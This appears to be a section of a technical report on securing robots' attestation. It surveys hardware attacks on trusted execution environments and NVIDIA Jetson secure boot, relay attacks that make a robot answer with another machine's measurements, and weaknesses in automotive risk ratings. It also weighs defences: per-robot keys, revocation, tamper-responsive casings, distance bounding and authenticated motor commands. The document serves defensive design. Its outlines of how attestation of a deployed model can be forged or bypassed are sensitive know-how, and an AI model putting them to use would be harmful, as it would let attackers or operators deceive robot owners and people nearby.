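| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | NVIDIA's attestation |
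|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | No effect reported |
| WireTap | Intel third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes | No effect reported |
| TEE.fail | Intel fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program on an AMD server | Passed without TEE protection |

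WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. Under one key, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so someone who watches the memory traffic can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to a decision to protect more memory. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided it but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server design covers up to a terabyte.

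The Intel key in TEE.fail came from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. The researchers could use it to sign any report on any computer. Their equipment cost less than a hundredth of the previous estimate for equipment of this kind, which they put at about $170,000. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system. This requirement would stop a visitor to the server room but not the server's operator.

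KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that the attack leaves no trace. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports how long the WireTap attack takes.

Few robots contain a server processor, and many small robot computers have their memory soldered to the board, which leaves no slot for an interposer. These attacks matter more when a robot depends on a server. If a vulnerable server held the warehouse owner's key for signing lift permits, an attacker who extracted the key could issue permits for any force the arm's safety controller allows.

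### NVIDIA's attestation

A robot's control model might run on NVIDIA chips in the cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the customer checks such a server by verifying a report from the Intel processor together with one from the NVIDIA chip.

Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers didn't extract a key from the NVIDIA chip, and its report was genuine. But because the Intel report was forged, the customer had no reliable evidence that the two chips were in the same machine.

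A company that ran the warehouse arm's model could deceive the owner by reporting that the approved model was running on a protected server while sending the arm's camera images to an ordinary server.

### AMD's root secret

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts earlier attacks on the small security processor inside AMD's chips. In 2021, researchers disturbed the processor's voltage as it started, making it load firmware that AMD hadn't signed, which let them extract attestation secrets. In 2023, an attack called faulTPM used similar techniques to compromise the firmware TPM in AMD's PC processors. faulTPM raises the question of how well the keys in NVIDIA's Jetson computers would resist a physical attack, but it doesn't show that they would fail, because Jetson's firmware TPM runs on different hardware.

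Shen and Qin's own attack, on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, needs no physical access. Each processor contains a root secret, from which it derives a different signing secret for each firmware version. In simplified form,

secret for version v = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times.

The secret for firmware version 20 comes from hashing a root secret 235 times, and the secret for version 21 from hashing it 234 times. Someone who steals version 20's secret can hash it once more to get version 19's, but can't reverse the hash to get version 21's, so a firmware update should make the stolen secret useless. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, so they could calculate the secret for every version, including future AMD releases.

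The attacker needs full control of the server and the ability to load old firmware. A robot owner can't prevent the attack by asking the cloud company to lock its server room.

AMD replied in April that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an older flaw it had already disclosed. This isn't very reassuring, because the older flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and customers were supposed to detect old firmware by its version number, which an attacker with the root secret can forge. Shen and Qin suggest deriving the secret from the firmware's contents as well as its version, but this would make it impossible to return to an earlier version when an update causes trouble.

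### The computers inside robots

On 3 September 2026 the security company ONEKEY disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor computers. Kaiser reports in *Security Advisory* that someone with physical access could bypass secure boot, take full control of the operating system, and obtain the key that encrypts the robot's disk. On the warehouse arm, that would expose the control model and let the attacker replace it.

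The disk key is not an attestation key, so this attack alone doesn't let someone forge reports on another computer. It may still defeat a poorly designed check, because it misuses startup code that NVIDIA supplied, and that code's hash would be correct. To have a chance of detecting the attack, a verifier would have to measure both the settings that control startup and the model.

A similar flaw had appeared in March. It affects the same three product families and also requires physical access, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Updating to version 36.5 of Jetson's software fixed the March flaw, but Kaiser lists 36.5.0 among the versions with the new flaw. NVIDIA fixed the new flaw in versions 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1. The 38 series, which runs on some Thor computers, had no fix yet when ONEKEY published.

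NVIDIA can't repair a flaw in the Tegra X2, an older chip, because the faulty code is part of the silicon. Red Hot Cyber reports that an attacker with access to a USB port could bypass secure boot on every device with this chip. A robot that uses the chip will have the flaw until its owner replaces the computer.

Chips designed to withstand physical attack can protect keys better. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how researchers used a laser to make a chip built to guard keys run their own firmware. Their further attacks on the chip's separate storage for secrets failed. A robot with such a chip might keep its key secret even if an attacker defeated the chip's other protections. Malicious firmware might still be able to use a key it can't read, so the verifier would want the chip replaced after any such attack.

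### Physical attacks as "out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not regard the 2025 attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its server protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. In response to the two earlier attacks, Intel advised anyone relying on a server to find out how well the server's surroundings protect it.

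According to Intel (2026), its memory encryption gives only partial confidentiality against a physical attacker and doesn't stop the attacker from putting old data back into memory. An optional mode adds some protection against altered data.

This is defensible for a server in a guarded building, where the chip protects against malicious software and the guards prevent physical tampering. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. A leased robot raises the same problem, because the lessee has plenty of time to open it and may be the person whose changes the attestation is supposed to reveal.

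Standard risk assessments can hide this difference. Breier and Hou examined the three example methods in the main cybersecurity standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434, for rating how feasible an attack is. One automatically gives any attack that needs physical access the lowest rating. Another multiplies four scores:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V is 0.20 for a physical attack, and the product of the other three factors is at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91. Any value of E up to 1.05 is rated "very low". A key shared by the whole fleet and exposed through an open maintenance port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip.

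The third method adds up points for difficulty, and its result depends heavily on who the attacker is. Suppose an attack on the warehouse arm takes a week (1 point), some skill (3), public information (0) and specialised equipment (4). A lessee's unlimited access adds no points, so the total is 8, which means "high" feasibility. A stranger would have to remove the computer and put it back unnoticed, which adds 10 points. The total of 18 means "medium" feasibility, so a robot maker that considers only strangers will underestimate the risk.

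Breier and Hou argue that an owner's attack on their own car belongs in the assessment if it endangers others, for example by defeating a speed limiter. Removing a robot's force limit is a close equivalent. They also reviewed ten published attacks on car components. Only four attacked a cryptographic calculation, while seven involved a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update function. A buyer who asks only how well the chip protects its key could miss an easier attack through one of those functions.

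### An honest answer from the wrong machine

An attacker may not need the key. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a relay attack on computers with a TPM. On a delivery robot, the attack would work as follows.

1. An inspector stops the robot on the pavement and sends it a nonce.
2. Malicious software on the robot forwards the nonce to a second machine in the attacker's workshop, which runs the approved model.
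3. The second machine's chip signs its measurements and the nonce.
4. The robot passes this answer to the inspector.

The certificate, the hashes and the nonce are all correct, but they describe the machine in the workshop. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, because the attacker substitutes their own chip for the one the user expects, as a cuckoo does with eggs. The attack works because the certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which machine contains it.

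Cutting the robot's network connection doesn't stop an attacker who has extracted the key from their own TPM. They can put the key in the malicious software, which can then answer attestation challenges without contacting the workshop.

The warehouse owner can stop the basic version of the attack by recording the public key of each arm's chip at installation and rejecting every other key. An inspector who meets an unfamiliar robot needs another way to learn which key to expect, and Parno compares several options.

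| Method | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A port wired directly to the chip | Manufacturers must agree on a new connector | It doesn't exist on current machines |
| A fingerprint of the key, printed on the case | A label, and a phone or other device to check it | Someone can replace the label |
| A certificate naming the machine | Somebody must establish which chip is in it | The inspector must match the name to the machine |

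Parno considered the direct port the most secure but the printed fingerprint more practical. Adding public keys to China's humanoid registry would combine the last two methods.

Even then, an attacker could leave the robot's original computer in place, running the approved model, and connect a second computer to the motors. The original would answer every challenge correctly with the expected key while the second drove the robot.

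### Unique keys and revocation

Each robot needs its own key, as Unitree's shared Bluetooth key showed in 2025. Chuang and colleagues found the same weakness on Secret Network, a blockchain system whose participants all share one master key. They could obtain that key by attacking a single machine. Unique keys require an extra step at the factory and a record of every key, and they don't help if the maker's cloud service discloses them, as Unitree's did.

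The verifier must also check which robot a key belongs to. The key extracted in TEE.fail was unique to one machine, but it could sign reports for any computer because many services accept any genuine Intel key. If the warehouse verifier accepts only keys from the warehouse's own 200 arms, it will reject a key taken from someone else's robot, but a thief who copies the key from arm 17 can still impersonate that arm.

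Revocation means telling verifiers to reject a key. It works only after somebody discovers the theft, and the thief can use the key for

time to discover the theft + time for every verifier to receive the update.

If the owner notices the theft after 30 days, verifiers that update their revocation lists daily could accept the stolen key for up to 31 days. The Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, so the owner could take much longer to notice. Short-lived certificates don't solve this, because a thief with the key can also request the next certificate. The owner might notice the same key answering from two places, unless the attacker keeps the real robot offline.

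Revocation is most expensive when a flaw affects every chip of a type. Intel has indicated that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Rejecting all affected chips would mean replacing working hardware. Some services have instead begun to check that a server is in a secure location, or to accept only particular processors known to be in one, but a robot on a public street can't meet either condition.

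### Casings that reveal or resist tampering

A tamper-evident seal costs little and shows that someone has opened the robot, but only if somebody inspects the seal. It suits the warehouse, where a technician could check 200 seals during maintenance. It is much less useful on a household robot whose owner broke the seal.

A tamper-responsive casing erases the key when someone opens it, so attestation then fails even if nobody inspects the robot. The casing needs sensors and a power source that works when the robot is off, and it must tolerate vibration and collisions. If each arm had one false alarm every five years, a fleet of 200 arms would have about 40 a year, and each false alarm would leave an arm idle until somebody installed a new key. Authorised repairs would cause more key erasures.

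Protection can also go inside the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for controlling who can use AI chips, includes secure enclosures and circuits that detect attempts to disturb a chip's operation. Parno notes that TPMs are cheap partly because their designers protected them only against software attacks, and that a full secure coprocessor costs more. The TEE in a Level 1 Indian drone may likewise offer little protection against an attacker with physical access to the circuit board.

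Neither seals nor sensors stop an attack that needs only software, such as the one on AMD's root secret.

### Measuring the distance to the chip

Distance-bounding uses the speed of light to limit how far away the answering chip can be. If the chip takes time t_sign to produce its answer and the inspector receives it after time t_total, then

distance ≤ c × (t_total − t_sign) / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The inspector has to know t_sign very precisely. An error of one millisecond changes the result by 150 kilometres. To place the chip within 1.5 metres, the error must be no more than 10 nanoseconds.

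In 2008 a TPM took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably. Parno calculated that a signal could circle the earth about four times while a TPM produced one signature, so the method was impractical with those chips. A dedicated radio circuit that sent a very simple reply could be fast enough, but every robot would need this extra hardware, and the circuit would have to share a secret with the attestation chip.

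A precise distance measurement would stop the relay to the workshop, but it wouldn't expose a copied key on the robot or a second computer bolted inside the casing, because both are at the right distance.

### Connecting the chip to the motors

Guarding against the second computer requires evidence that the chip answering the challenge also controls the robot's movement. Asking the robot to raise its arm in a random pattern doesn't provide this evidence, because the second computer could make the movement while the original signs the answer.

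A stronger design would have the motor drives, the circuits that feed power to the motors, obey only commands authenticated with a secret they share with the chip. For each command, the drive would check

tag = HMAC(shared secret, command + counter),

and the counter must be higher than the last one it accepted. HMAC is fast enough for frequent checks, whereas a signature may not be. The second computer doesn't have the secret, so the drives would ignore it. The chip should release the secret only to software whose measurements match the approved values.

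An arm with six joints might need six drives that can do this, and a technician who replaces one must pair it with the chip. The pairing procedure must also resist misuse, or an attacker could pair the drives with a different chip. An attacker could also fit ordinary drives that accept any command, but that is more work than copying a key, and the attacker would have to repeat it on every robot.

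The approved computer would also still depend on its cameras. An attacker who fed it recorded images of an empty aisle could make the right model, running on the right chip, send properly authenticated commands that drive the arm into a worker.
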